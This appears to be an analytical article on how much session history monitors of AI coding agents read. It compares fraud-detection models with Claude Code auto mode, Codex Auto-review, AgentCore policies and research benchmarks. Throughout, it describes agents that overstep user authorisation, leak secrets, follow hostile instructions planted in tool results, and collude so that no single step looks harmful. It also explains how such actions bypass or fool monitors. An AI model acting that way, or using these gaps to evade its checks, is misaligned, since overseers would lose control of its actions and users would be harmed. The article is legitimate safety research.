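Adding records can make a model worse when its input length is limited. Braithwaite and colleagues tested models on three sources of Nubank transactions, labelled A, B and C. Models that read only A, or only A and B, did better than one that read all three, because transactions from C took up space that more useful ones would have filled. In *Multi-Stream Temporal Fusion for Financial Fraud Detection* (2026), too, the choice of event streams mattered more than the choice between a transformer and an LSTM. That paper's models read at most 120 events per stream. It asserts that real fraud systems typically need several thousand, but its experiments do not test this.

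Revolut's model shows how a small state can make up for a limited window. The model reads at most 6,500 events per customer, so it loses the oldest events of very active customers. Ostroukhov and colleagues therefore add a profile with the dates of important first events, such as the first deposit, and facts such as the customer's plan and region. In the smallest version of the model, adding the profile to the event history raised precision on fraud by 47% and recall by 86%. They did not test the dates separately, so some of this gain may come from the other facts.

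Even a complete record of one customer can leave out important information. On money laundering, the Revolut model scored 47% below the bank's existing system, which also looks at connections between accounts. No amount of history from a single account could close that gap. A monitor that reads one session at a time has a similar problem when an AI agent shares its work with other agents.

### How much login history is enough?

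Risk-based authentication applies the same idea to logins. A website records details such as the browser, device and location at each login. If a new login differs too much from earlier ones, the site asks for more proof, such as a code sent by email. A wrongly suspected user can therefore usually continue after a short delay.

One common way to score a login compares how usual a detail is on the whole site with how usual it is for this user:

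risk = p(x) / p(x | u)

Here x is the detail, p(x) is its share of all logins to the site, and p(x | u) is its share of user u's own past logins. When the site checks several details, it multiplies their ratios.

Suppose a user has logged in 12 times, 11 times from Spain and once from Portugal, on a site where 10% of all logins come from Spain, 2% from Portugal and 3% from Norway (all invented numbers). A login from Spain scores 0.10 ÷ (11/12), or about 0.11, and one from Portugal scores 0.02 ÷ (1/12), or 0.24. The user has never logged in from Norway, so the site has to assume a small share to avoid dividing by zero. If it assumes 1%, a login from Norway scores 0.03 ÷ 0.01, or 3. The site might allow the first two and challenge the third. The score uses only counts, so the order of the logins doesn't affect it.

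Wiefling and colleagues followed 780 users of an online service for 1.8 years in *What's in Score for Website Users* (2021). They set the login scoring to block attackers of different skill and counted how often it would have challenged real users. When set to block attackers who knew little about their victim, it mostly did not challenge real users. When set to block targeted attackers, who resemble the real user most closely, how often it challenged real users depended strongly on the scoring method. The rate of challenges fell as the login history grew.

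They also measured how many past logins a site needs before it challenges the typical user on fewer than half of their logins. In most settings, one or none was enough, even against targeted attackers. Half is a generous limit, since most people would be annoyed by having to enter a code at every third login. The result still makes sense because people tend to log in from the same one or two devices, so a single earlier login shows much of their pattern.

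A later study of a much larger service, *Pump Up Password Security!* (2022), also found that challenges were rare, even with settings that blocked more than 99% of attacks by people who had the right password and imitated some of the user's circumstances. How often a person logged in significantly affected how many challenges they faced. Both results come from login records, which can show how much work a history-dependent check causes but not whether users understood why they were challenged or could have predicted it.

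### What carries over to AI agents

Aggregates are the easiest to apply to AI agents. An operator can count the emails an agent has sent or add up the money it has moved, as a bank does with card transactions.

Comparison with past habits is harder to transfer to agents. A cardholder has years of fairly stable behaviour, while an agent may issue refunds in one session and book flights in the next. Coinbase's test with the wrong customer's history did not involve agents, but it suggests that comparing an agent with its behaviour on a different task could be much worse than making no comparison. The comparison may work well for an agent that runs the same job every night, because that agent does have habits. For one-off tasks, the user's request is probably a better standard than the agent's past behaviour.

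At Ant, 77% of payments in the business that serves small merchants came with no history. Many agent sessions also have no useful past to compare with. Because each session starts empty, a monitor that relies on history has little to use for the first few actions.

Revolut's engineers also tested what happens when the newest events arrive too late for the model to read them. Neither precision nor recall on fraud fell by more than 0.2%. Such a delay matters little to a bank because a customer's habits do not change in a few seconds. An agent's latest step can matter far more. If an agent opens a confidential record and then immediately tries to send an email, a monitor that has not yet received the first event will miss the only sign that the email is risky.

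The shortage of labelled harms looks like the biggest obstacle, but recent fraud research suggests that training on unlabelled histories first can reduce the number of labels needed. One of Ant's businesses had only 732 confirmed bad payments to train on. Han and colleagues first trained a model on 24.5 million unlabelled payment histories by having it match the earlier part of each history with a summary of what came next. After this step, a model trained on 76 of the 732 cases beat one trained on all of them without it. The model later caught 24.6% of the fraud when the candidate summaries in the first step had similar amounts of activity, but only 5.6% when it could find the right match from the amount of activity alone. Both figures assume that the firm intervenes in 0.5% of payments.

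A company that runs many agents may have millions of unlabelled sessions, so it could try the same approach. But the model may learn less from each session than from each payment, because payments all have much the same form while a session can contain almost any kind of work. Ant also used its full set of labelled cases to choose between versions of the model, so the method used more than 76 labelled cases in total.

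General-purpose language models may need even fewer labels. In the Coinbase data, a wave of 206 frauds began after the conventional model was last trained. Sonnet 4.6 had no labelled examples of this pattern either, yet its recall on the wave was 38 points higher than the conventional model's. Coinbase knows this only because it later learned which payments were fraudulent. An operator without such records could run the same kind of monitor on its agents, but could not measure what share of the harm the monitor stopped.

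Error rates that work for payments may also be too high for agents, because an agent takes many more actions in a row. Ant's limit of 0.5% allows one intervention in every 200 payments, so an ordinary customer might be interrupted once in several months. Suppose a monitor wrongly stops 0.5% of an agent's harmless actions, and its errors are independent. In a session of 200 harmless actions, the chance of at least one wrongful stop is 1 − 0.995²⁰⁰, or about 63%. Asking for a quick confirmation instead of denying the action, as login checks can, might make these errors more bearable. But people often hand work to an agent so that they can do something else, so nobody may be there to answer.

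## What session history do deployed agent guardrails read?

Few operators of AI agents have the records of confirmed harm that banks have, but some companies have put monitors into everyday use anyway. In Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, coding agents that write and run software on a user's computer, a language model can now approve or deny actions in the user's place. Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, the platform behind the temporal policies described earlier, uses a rule engine instead. The three monitors read different parts of the session history.

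### Claude Code's auto mode

Claude Code used to ask its user before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and that some stopped paying close attention to what they were approving. Users could avoid the requests by running the agent in a sandbox, which limits what a program can reach but takes work to maintain, or by switching the requests off, which left them with no protection. Auto mode, which Anthropic launched in March 2026, has a model answer the requests instead. Interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor now start in auto mode, according to the December 2026 version of Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

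At launch, auto mode sorted actions into three tiers. The first let through tools that could not change anything, such as file reads and text searches, and anything the user's settings always allowed. Auto mode suspended the broadest of those settings, such as permission to run any shell command, because they would have let the riskiest actions through unchecked. The second tier let through edits inside the project folder, which the user could review later. Everything else, including most shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project folder, went to the third tier, a language model that Anthropic calls the classifier.

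The classifier works in two stages. It first gives a one-word answer on whether to block the action, with an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If the answer is no, the action runs. If it is yes, the classifier receives the same input again with an instruction to reason carefully, and its new answer is final. The second stage can remove false denials, but it can't catch harmful actions that the first stage let through, and it adds a miss whenever it releases a harmful action.

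The classifier read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removed the agent's prose because it might lead the classifier to a bad decision, for example by claiming that the user had implicitly approved something. It also removed tool results because hostile instructions usually enter a session through the web pages and files they contain. Anthropic chose this mix after testing fuller and shorter transcripts. The drawback is that the transcript often doesn't show where a detail came from. If a user says "cancel my job" and the agent tries to cancel job abc123, the transcript doesn't show whether the agent found that name in a list or made it up.

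Anthropic has since changed what the classifier reads. The September 2026 version of *Choose a permission mode* lists its inputs as user messages, tool calls other than read-only lookups, and CLAUDE.md, a file of standing instructions for a project. Before a command that could discard unsaved work, the software also checks whether any exists and gives the classifier the result. Customers can attach notes to a tool result for the classifier to read. The default classifier model is now Claude Sonnet 5 instead of Sonnet 4.6.

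Several of the default rules depend explicitly on session history. The agent may delete the exact jobs it created earlier in the session. But the classifier blocks it from deleting a database or similar resource it did not create, unless the user named that resource. The classifier also treats online copies of the project as trusted if the user set them up before the session began, but not if the agent added them later.

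A user can also set a limit in conversation, such as "don't push", which forbids the agent to upload its changes. The limit holds until the user lifts it in a later message. The software does not store it as a rule, so the classifier has to read it from the transcript at every check, and the limit can be lost if compaction removes the message. For a guarantee, Anthropic recommends a fixed deny rule, which needs no session history.

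When an agent hands work to a second agent, the monitor also has to decide whose history to read. In the second agent's session, the first agent's instructions replace the user's message, so anything they ask for looks authorised. The classifier therefore checks the instructions before the second agent starts, while it can still compare them with what the user wrote. It then checks each of the second agent's actions, and reviews the full list of actions when the work is finished.

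### Error rates in auto mode

Anthropic tested the launch version on three sets of actions. The first was a sample of real tool calls by employees. The second contained real "overeager" actions, in which the agent tried to help but went beyond what the user had authorised. The third contained synthetic attempts to send private data out of the company.

| | False denials, 10,000 real calls | Misses, 52 real overeager actions | Misses, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
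|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage released roughly 95% of the harmless calls that the first stage had flagged, which cut false denials from about 850 to about 40. It also released about 11% of the flagged overeager actions.

The miss rate is very uncertain because it is based on only 52 cases. A rate of 17% is about 9 misses, which gives a 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. The interval for false denials is much narrower, about 0.3% to 0.5%, because that sample is much larger. The 52 cases also come from sessions in which an employee denied the action or someone flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overreach that nobody noticed, and the interval does not account for this.

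In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. For example, a user might ask the agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the agent might then try to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that approval as covering the new one. So these errors came from the history that the classifier did read. Anthropic tried to fix the problem by rewording the classifier's instructions, but found no version whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

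The false denials may be easier to tolerate. Even at a rate of 0.4%, they accumulate over a long session, but a denial does not stop the session or leave it waiting for an absent user. The agent receives the refusal as the result of its tool call and usually finds another approach.

### People and the classifier on the same commands

Whether a 17% miss rate is acceptable depends partly on how well people do the same job. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports a study of 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command in place of its original text. The command never ran, even if the tester approved it.

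The testers denied 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%, while auto mode blocked 937, or 89%. Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester had approved and allowed only 6 that a tester had denied. Both allowed 110 commands.

The testers also denied a smaller share of the dangerous commands as sessions went on, from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Someone who has followed a session from the start could know more of its history than any classifier, but that helps little if they have stopped reading the requests.

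The study probably overstates the gap between the classifier and careful users. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had little to lose by clicking "approve". The commands were also clearly dangerous, and the classifier may do less well when a command is dangerous only because the agent misread what the user wanted. The study doesn't report how often the classifier or the testers wrongly denied commands, so it compares only how many dangerous commands each stopped.

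Anthropic also looked at real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Among these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. But users chose their own mode, and Anthropic's documentation recommends manual approval for sensitive work, so some of the difference may come from riskier tasks rather than worse reviewing.

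### Codex Auto-review

Codex relies on a sandbox for most of its protection. Inside it, the agent can read files, edit those in chosen folders and run local commands without approval. It has to request approval to do more, such as edit a file elsewhere or reach a blocked website. Auto-review, which OpenAI released in April 2026, sends these requests and some from connected apps to a second Codex agent, the reviewer.

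The reviewer gets the exact request and what OpenAI's *Auto-review* calls a compact transcript. The transcript typically includes the user's messages, the updates the agent showed the user, and relevant tool calls with their results. It leaves out the agent's hidden reasoning. The reviewer can also make read-only lookups, but rarely does. OpenAI (2026) describes the input to the reviewer it uses internally as the planned action and "recent context", so the reviewer probably does not get the full history of a long session.

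Anthropic and OpenAI made opposite choices about the agent's prose and the tool results. Codex's reviewer may be able to see that job abc123 came from a list of the user's own jobs, but any hostile text in a tool result can reach the reviewer as well as the agent.

If the reviewer approves the action, it runs. If the reviewer denies it, the agent gets the reason and an instruction not to pursue the same outcome by another route. The agent may continue only with a materially safer approach, and otherwise has to stop and ask the user. The user can approve a denied action for one retry.

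Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, describe a snapshot of 10,000 agent actions inside OpenAI. The agent carried out 9,280 of them within the sandbox, without review. Manual approval would have interrupted people for each of the other 720. The automatic reviewer approved 713 of these and denied 7. After four of the denials the agent found a safer way, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

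The snapshot shows that Auto-review rarely blocks actions, but it doesn't measure how often the decisions are correct. Nobody reports how many of the 713 approved actions were harmful or how many of the 7 denied ones were harmless. A separate sample, in which the reviewer approved 99.1% of requests that users had approved, gives a better idea of false denials. The other 0.9% were false denials if the users were right each time, but their approval is weak evidence that a request was harmless because they approve almost everything.

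Trębacz and colleagues measured misses on synthetic cases because real traffic contains too few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of overeager actions, a miss rate of 9.7%. This is within the 9% to 30% interval for auto mode, which missed 17% of Anthropic's 52 real cases. On hostile instructions planted in tool results, the reviewer denied 99.3% of attempts to run an attacker's code, expose secrets or upload data. When other kinds of harm, such as deleting data, were included, it denied 90.2%. The team says the reviewer missed these other harms mainly because they were not serious enough for it to deny.

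Trębacz and colleagues write that Auto-review "sacrifices determinism for expressivity" compared with traditional security systems. A language model can judge requests that the people who wrote the rules didn't foresee, but it may judge the same request differently the next time. They don't expect systems of this kind ever to offer firm guarantees.

### When the request leaves the limits unsaid

Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, tested both tools and a third coding agent, Qwen Code, on 128 routine maintenance tasks. Many of the requests left out a limit that mattered. In one task, the user asks the agent to delete old files belonging to a range of tickets but does not say whose. Under the answer key, the agent may delete only the user's own files.

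Claude Code's classifier missed 13 of 24 actions that broke such limits (54%) and denied 37% of the permitted actions. Codex's reviewer missed 78 of 84 (93%) and denied 10% of the permitted actions. These rates can't be used to rank the two monitors, because each judged only its own agent's actions. Neither monitor denied forbidden actions at a significantly higher rate than permitted ones.

These rates are far worse than the companies' own because the benchmark is deliberately ambiguous. Across all three tools, 132 of the 143 forbidden actions broke a rule that appeared in neither the user's request nor any tool result, so no amount of session history could have supplied it. When Yang and colleagues added a sentence stating the limits and had the monitors judge the same actions again, Claude Code's miss rate on them fell from 67% to 8%, and Codex's fell from 92% to between 20% and 26%. False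 denials also became rarer.

Under Anthropic's own policy, an action can be unauthorised even if nobody has forbidden it. The classifier must treat whatever the agent chooses for itself as unauthorised until the user agrees. For example, "clean up my branches" does not authorise deleting a whole batch of them. By that standard, the classifier should have stopped many of these actions even without the extra sentence.

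### Temporal policies in AgentCore

AWS's temporal policies are explicit rules that leave no room for this kind of interpretation. The customer writes them in a language called Dogwood, and the engine allows a request only if at least one rule permits it and none forbids it. The engine records each session's events with their inputs and outputs, and rules can refer to those events.

The share-sale rule mentioned earlier is the company's main example. To match, an approval must have come within the previous hour, for the same resource, the same stock and the same number of shares, and its recorded output must say that the approver agreed. Suppose an agent gets approval at 10:00 to sell 100 shares, and no other rule permits sales:

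| Time | Request | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:40 | Sell 100 shares | Allow | Matching approval 40 minutes ago |
| 10:45 | Sell 150 shares | Deny | Approval was for 100 |
| 10:50 | Sell 100 shares again | Allow | The same approval still matches |
| 11:05 | Sell 100 shares | Deny | Approval is 65 minutes old |

Auto mode's classifier sometimes gets cases like the 10:45 request wrong, because an earlier approval covers something similar. This rule compares the numbers, so the earlier approval can't be extended to the new request. The 10:50 sale shows the weakness of a literal rule. Whoever approved the sale of 100 shares may not have meant to allow 200, but under this rule the approval doesn't expire after one use. The customer would need a second rule to limit the number of sales.

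Dogwood has four temporal operators. "Formerly within" checks whether a matching event occurred in the window, as in the share rule. "Since within" checks whether a condition has held since some event, so a rule could allow a report to go out only if nobody has edited it since its approval. "Count" and "sum" add up matching events, for example to limit the number of refunds or their total. The count includes the current request, so a rule for at most three refunds has to permit a count of three. A policy can use up to three of these operators, and an engine can hold up to 25 temporal policies.

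Besides having a 24-hour maximum, a condition can't look outside the current session. A limit of three refunds therefore resets with each new session. The customer's own software generates the session IDs, so how well the limit works depends on how that software groups requests.

When a policy denies an action, the engine records it in the history as an error, so a rule that looks for a successful approval ignores it. The engine records a result only after the action has finished, so an agent has to wait for the approval to come back before it tries to sell.

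If the customer adds or changes a temporal policy, the engine ends every open session that uses such policies. AWS explains that a session's history is meaningful only under the rules in force when the session began. If the customer edits a policy at 10:20, the 10:40 sale fails, and the agent has to open a new session and get a new approval. An empty history makes the share rule stricter, but it can make other rules looser. For example, a rule against outside email after a confidential read would not block an email in the new session because the earlier read is no longer on record, even if the agent still has the confidential figure in its working notes.

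AWS does not publish how often temporal policies miss violations or wrongly deny actions, and general rates would mean little because each customer writes different rules. Before enforcing a policy, a customer can run it in a mode that only logs what it would have decided, then compare those decisions with the correct ones.

### The three systems side by side

| | Claude Code auto mode | Codex Auto-review | AgentCore temporal policies |
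|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Actions that no fixed rule settles, except read-only actions and most edits in the working folder | Requests to leave the sandbox and other actions that need approval | Requests that pass through the AgentCore gateway |
| History it reads | User messages, standing instructions and tool calls other than read-only lookups | Compact transcript of user messages, visible agent updates, and tool calls with results | Recorded events from one session, up to 24 hours back |
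| Who decides | A language model, in up to two stages | A second Codex agent | Rules that the customer wrote |
| After a denial | The agent tries another way; repeated denials bring in the user | The agent takes a safer route or asks the user; repeated denials end the turn | The request fails and goes on record as an error |

Each system would also handle the earlier pair of identical emails differently. If the agent opened the help page or the confidential record with an ordinary file read, auto mode's classifier would now receive neither the read nor its result, so it would have to judge the email by what the user asked for. Codex's reviewer could compare the email with the tool result if the compact transcript included that result. AgentCore would reliably deny the second email for up to 24 hours, but only if someone had already written a rule about confidential records.

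### Limits on repeated denials

Both coding tools also count their own denials. In Claude Code, auto mode pauses after 3 denials in a row or 20 in total, and the user has to decide on the next action. Any allowed action resets the consecutive count, while the total carries on through the session until it reaches 20. Codex's reviewer stops the agent after 3 denials in a row or 10 among the last 50 reviews within one turn, which is the agent's work on a single user message.

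These limits themselves depend on session history. An agent can try again after a denied action early in a session, but denying the same action after 19 earlier denials can stop the work. Claude Code needs only two counters to apply its limits. Codex must record which of the last 50 reviews were denials, because a denial stops counting after 50 newer reviews.

As a result, the two tools react to different patterns. Suppose a monitor wrongly denies every tenth action it checks. Claude Code would pause at the 200th checked action, when the total reaches 20. Codex would never stop, because the last 50 reviews would never contain more than 5 denials. If two denials and two approvals alternated instead, Codex would stop at the 18th review, with the tenth denial, but Claude Code would continue until the 38th. A running total eventually interrupts any session that is long enough, even if errors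 are rare, whereas a window reacts sooner to a cluster of denials but stops counting them as newer reviews replace them.

At launch, Claude Code ended an unattended session that reached the denial limit. Anthropic now lets the session continue without the denied action. This saves the rest of a long job after a string of false denials, but it also means an agent can keep trying to do something harmful without having its session ended. AgentCore has no built-in limit of this kind, although customers could presumably write one, since the engine records each denial.

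### Which actions reach the monitor

A monitor can't stop an action that never reaches it, however much history it reads. In the OpenAI snapshot, 93% of actions ran without review. This isn't necessarily dangerous, because the sandbox prevents many kinds of harm. Claude Code likewise leaves most edits in the project folder unchecked. Yang and colleagues cite an earlier stress test of auto mode by Ji and colleagues, in which many actions that changed something bypassed the classifier.

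*guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and Bhuvaneswari, 2026) lists 15 routes by which an agent's decision can take effect and eight set-ups, one of which has no monitor. For each combination of route and set-up, it assesses whether the monitor would check the action. A gateway in front of web-based tools is certain to check only one route. Permission checks inside the agent's own software, where the paper places Claude Code's, cover five. A monitor in the kernel, the core of the operating system, could cover 13. Five routes bypass every monitor outside the kernel, even when several of those monitors are combined.

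They then ran a fixed script of 15 actions under each set-up and compared the monitor's log with a separate record from the kernel. Permission checks inside the agent's software and a gateway in front of its tools covered all 7 tool calls and none of the other 8 actions. ActPlane, a kernel-level monitor, checked 7 of those 8 actions and none of the tool calls. Together, these monitors would have checked 14 of the 15 actions.

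The script used only four of the 15 routes, so most of the paper's grid is still based on analysis. "Checked" means only that the monitor had a chance to decide, not that it decided correctly.

A kernel-level monitor reaches the most actions but provides the least history. It can record which file a program opened or which address it contacted, but not the content, the tool or the session. It could not apply the email rule on its own, because its records don't show which reads and emails belong to the same task. Toyoda and colleagues therefore recommend combining monitors at different levels.

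Overall coverage is the share of harmful actions that reach the monitor multiplied by the share of those that it stops. If 70% of harmful actions reach a monitor that stops 83% of them, the rate auto mode achieved on the 52 overeager actions, coverage is 0.70 × 0.83, or about 58%. If better use of history raised the share stopped to 95%, coverage would rise to about 67%. Routing 95% of harmful actions through the unchanged monitor would instead raise coverage to about 79%.

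## Does more history make an agent monitor more accurate?

Routing more actions through a monitor raises coverage only if the monitor judges them well, and session history is supposed to help it do so. A fair test would vary only how much of the session a monitor reads and count its errors. Few researchers have run such a test. The most direct attempt is *StepShield* (Felicia, Sasindran and colleagues, first released January 2026), which tested the same language-model judge with four different amounts of history.

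### No earlier steps, three, five or all

Their test cases are runs of coding agents, some of which turn harmful partway through, for example when the agent copies secrets to an outside address. Each harmful run has a label for its first harmful step. The judge, OpenAI's small model GPT-4.1-mini, goes through a run step by step and can raise an alarm at any point. The main measure is the early intervention rate:

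early intervention rate = harmful runs whose first alarm came in time ÷ harmful runs with any alarm

"In time" means at the first harmful step or up to three steps later. If the agent turns harmful at step 8, a first alarm at steps 8 to 11 counts, but one at step 6 is too early and one at step 13 is too late. Runs with early or late alarms still count in the denominator, but runs without any alarm do not. A judge that raised only one alarm in a thousand harmful runs would therefore score a perfect 1 if that alarm came in time.

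The paper therefore also reports recall, the share of harmful runs in which the judge raised an alarm at all. Multiplying the two measures gives the share of all harmful runs that the judge caught in time.

| Earlier steps shown | Early intervention rate | Recall | Caught in time, of all harmful runs | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.52 | 0.58 | 30% | 510 ms |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.60 | 34% | 620 ms |
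| 5 | 0.59 | 0.62 | 37% | 710 ms |
| All | 0.55 | 0.60 | 33% | 850 ms |

Detection was best when the judge saw five earlier steps. Felicia and colleagues conclude that the full history does worse because irrelevant early steps dilute the signal, but the numbers are too close to support this. Of the 639 harmful runs in the test, the judge raised an alarm in about 396 with five earlier steps and about 383 with the full history. If we treat these as two separate random samples, the 95% interval for the difference between 0.59 and 0.55 is about −0.03 to 0.11, so chance could explain it.

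The case for using some history rather than none is stronger. With some history, the monitor caught 37% of harmful runs in time, compared with 30% with none. The interval for that difference is roughly 1 to 12 percentage points.

Both intervals are rough. The judge saw the same runs each time, so a paired comparison could be more precise, but the paper doesn't report one. The intervals may also be too narrow, because the runs come from only 127 incident patterns, with about five harmful runs per pattern, and similar runs provide less information than unrelated ones. The paper reports that results varied by less than 0.02 across three repeats, which suggests the judge is fairly consistent on these cases but doesn't show that the same ranking would hold on others.

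The ranking has already changed once. In an earlier version of the paper, the early intervention rates for the same four settings were 0.52, 0.58, 0.59 and 0.60, so the full history had the highest rate.

The runs, which were generated by language models, are also too short to test long histories. They average 12.7 steps. In a 13-step run, the first harmful step was equally likely to be any step from 2 to 12. In 5 of 11 such runs, on average, it came at step 6 or earlier, so the judge saw the same input at that step whether it was given five earlier steps or all of them.

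The judge's instructions and the test set affected its score much more than the window did. With five earlier steps, the judge scored 0.38 when the researchers just asked whether the step was safe, and 0.59 when their instructions listed the kinds of harm and gave examples. On a separate set of 216 runs, built from incident patterns the team had not used during development, the same judge with the same window scored 0.89. It raised false alarms on 5.6% of the harmless runs in that set, compared with 36.4% in the set used for the table. The team did not repeat the window test on the separate set or report how false alarms changed with the window.

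The early intervention rate also overstates how well a monitor would work if it had to decide before each action runs, because it counts alarms that come three steps late, after the harmful action has happened. When the monitor saw five earlier steps, only 34% of first alarms came at the first harmful step or the one after it. Since recall was 0.62, the monitor raised an alarm that early in about 21% of all harmful runs. Nobody has published how the number of earlier steps affects this stricter figure.

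### Which records to include

Felicia and colleagues varied the number of steps, whereas Anthropic varied the kinds of record that the classifier read when it designed auto mode for Claude Code. The launch version read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, and Anthropic compared it with a fuller transcript and a shorter one.

On the test set of 52 real overeager actions, the classifier did worse with the fuller transcript, which added the agent's own messages and the tool results. Anthropic suspects that a short transcript is easier to read and gives the agent less room to influence the classifier with its own account of events. With the shorter transcript, which contained only tool calls, the classifier missed the fewest harmful actions but also denied things that users had plainly asked for.

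The user's messages mainly help the classifier avoid blocking actions the user asked for. Without them, deleting a folder looks equally suspicious whether or not the user requested it. But they also cause misses when the classifier treats them as consent to more than the user agreed to.

This comparison is limited evidence because Anthropic gives no error rates for the two alternatives and the test set is small. The fuller version also added the agent's explanations and tool results together, so we can't separate their effects. If the agent's persuasive explanations made the monitor less accurate, tool results might still be useful on their own.

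### History or present state?

Sometimes a monitor that seems to need more history needs up-to-date facts instead. In 2026, Apollo Research, a British AI safety company working with Anthropic, inserted synthetic attacks into real coding sessions to find where the classifier failed. Anthropic reports that it strengthened the classifier mainly by giving it more information about the environment, such as whether a code repository is public or has unsaved changes, along with new rules about handling data.

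Apollo then tested the updated classifier on a second set of attacks that Anthropic had never seen. It caught about half of the attacks that the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those that the earlier version had caught. Across both sets of attacks, the miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier received the new facts and the new rules at the same time, so we can't tell how much each contributed. Anthropic does not report whether false denials became more common.

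Such facts help a monitor judge an upload of code, for example. Uploading to a team's private repository is routine, but the same command may leak company secrets if the repository is public. The session may not show which it is, because somebody could have made the repository public last year, or five minutes ago in another window. A lookup just before the upload gives the right answer in both cases, however little of the session the monitor has read.

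In the earlier notation, this monitor computes v = f(a, e), where e is the state of the environment when the agent proposes the action. Like a history-dependent monitor, it can judge identical actions differently, but it does so when the environment differs and doesn't read any history.

A lookup can't find everything. If the agent deletes a file or changes a setting, the monitor can check the result later, but reading a confidential record usually leaves the record unchanged. In the example of the two identical emails, inspecting the help page, the customer record and the email would not show which page the agent had read. A user's permission, such as "you can delete the old backups", also changes nothing on the computer. For facts like these, the monitor needs either the history or a state built from it.

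### One action or the whole log

*ORBIT* (Hagag, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) compared two monitors for groups of AI agents that work together. Both used the same small judge, GPT-5 Nano. One saw each of an agent's messages or tool calls without context, while the other also saw the full log of what that agent had produced so far. Each monitor scored the message or call for suspiciousness from 0 to 1 and blocked it at 0.5 or above.

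| Test | Attacks that succeeded with no monitor | Monitor sees one item | Monitor sees the agent's full log |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser agents that receive harmful requests (100 cases) | 36% | 10% | 9% |
| Coding agents asked to write malware (160 cases) | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| One compromised coding agent (50 cases) | 72% | 12% | 12% |
| Colluding coding agents (50 cases) | 30% | 30% | 34% |

In the third test, an agent fixing a real software bug had secret instructions to also add a security flaw. Both monitors stopped most of these attempts, apparently because a dangerous line of code looks suspicious on its own. History adds little when the harm is already visible in the current action.

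In the last test, agents working on the same software each contributed a piece of a flaw, and each piece was harmless alone. History made no measurable difference, even though the harm was spread over several steps. This is probably because the history-reading monitor kept a separate log for each agent, so it could see everything one agent had done but couldn't compare it with another agent's changes. Revolut's model has the same limitation with money laundering, since a longer history of one party doesn't show what the other party did.

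Hagag and colleagues did not test a monitor with a combined log, so we don't know whether one would have done better. The judges' instructions may also have affected the result. The paper lists the warning signs the researchers gave the judges for three kinds of attack, none of which is collusion.

History did not clearly reduce false denials either. On 50 harmless coding tasks, the monitor made 27 false denials without history and 31 with it. When Hagag and colleagues raised the blocking threshold to 0.8, false denials fell to 10 without history and 5 with it, but the compromised agent then succeeded in 20% and 24% of cases, respectively.

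There are too few cases here to show that history is useless. For the colluding agents, the true effect of history could plausibly be anything from 14 percentage points fewer successful attacks to 22 points more. GPT-5 Nano is also a weak judge, and a stronger model might have made better use of the same log.

### When memory reduces false alarms

People often expect history to help a monitor catch more harm. In one experiment, it mostly helped the monitor leave harmless work alone.

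Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *DreamGuard*, built a small neural network that remembers the run as a fixed-size set of numbers, which it updates after every step instead of rereading the transcript. This memory is a state in the sense used earlier, but it is learned rather than written by a person. The network uses the memory and the proposed action to predict the situation after the action. It then estimates the risk that the action is harmful now and the risk that the run is heading towards harm. It also keeps running averages of the second estimate, so that several weak signs can add up.

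The team removed parts of the system one at a time and tested each version on ASSE-Security, a set of agent runs. F1 combines precision and recall in one score.

| Version | Harmful runs detected | Harmless runs stopped | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete system | 77.2% | 9.8% | 82.9 |
| Without the memory | 100% | 73.7% | 74.7 |
| With the memory, but without its first stage of training | 100% | 92.0% | 70.3 |
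| Without the running averages | 70.1% | 10.9% | 77.8 |

Without its memory, the system caught every harmful run, but it also stopped nearly three in four harmless ones. With the memory, it could apparently recognise many suspicious-looking steps as normal for the task. In the fraud test at Coinbase, two of the three models also blocked fewer payments when given history.

Part of this difference may come from the thresholds for stopping a run, which the team chose using another dataset, SafetyDrift. They published no results for other thresholds. A higher threshold might have prevented many of the memoryless version's false alarms, but with fewer detections. The choice of threshold is less likely to explain the effect of removing the running averages, because without them the system both detected fewer harmful runs and stopped slightly more harmless ones.

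The third row shows that memory can also increase false alarms. The complete system first learns how agent runs usually unfold, then learns to recognise risk. When Lin and colleagues skipped the first stage, the system still had its memory but stopped 92% of harmless runs, more than the version with no memory.

An operator also can't assume that a memory learned from one kind of work will be as accurate on another. The complete system stopped 3.7% of harmless runs in held-out cases from SafetyDrift, the dataset it was trained on, but 29.4% in AgentDojo, a benchmark of office-style tasks with hostile instructions hidden in tool results.

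### Judging a run before it ends

Researchers often test monitors on complete transcripts, which show what happened after an action. A monitor that decides before the action runs never has this information. *HINTBench* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) measured how much difference this information makes.

Their benchmark covers agents that go wrong without an attacker, for example by sending private notes to the wrong contact. Its runs average 24 steps, about twice as many as in the window test above. In the main test, language models read 400 generated runs that contained such errors and 136 that did not, and judged whether each was unsafe. In a second test, the team cut off each of the 400 harmful runs right after its first risky action and mixed them with 400 partial runs that contained nothing risky.

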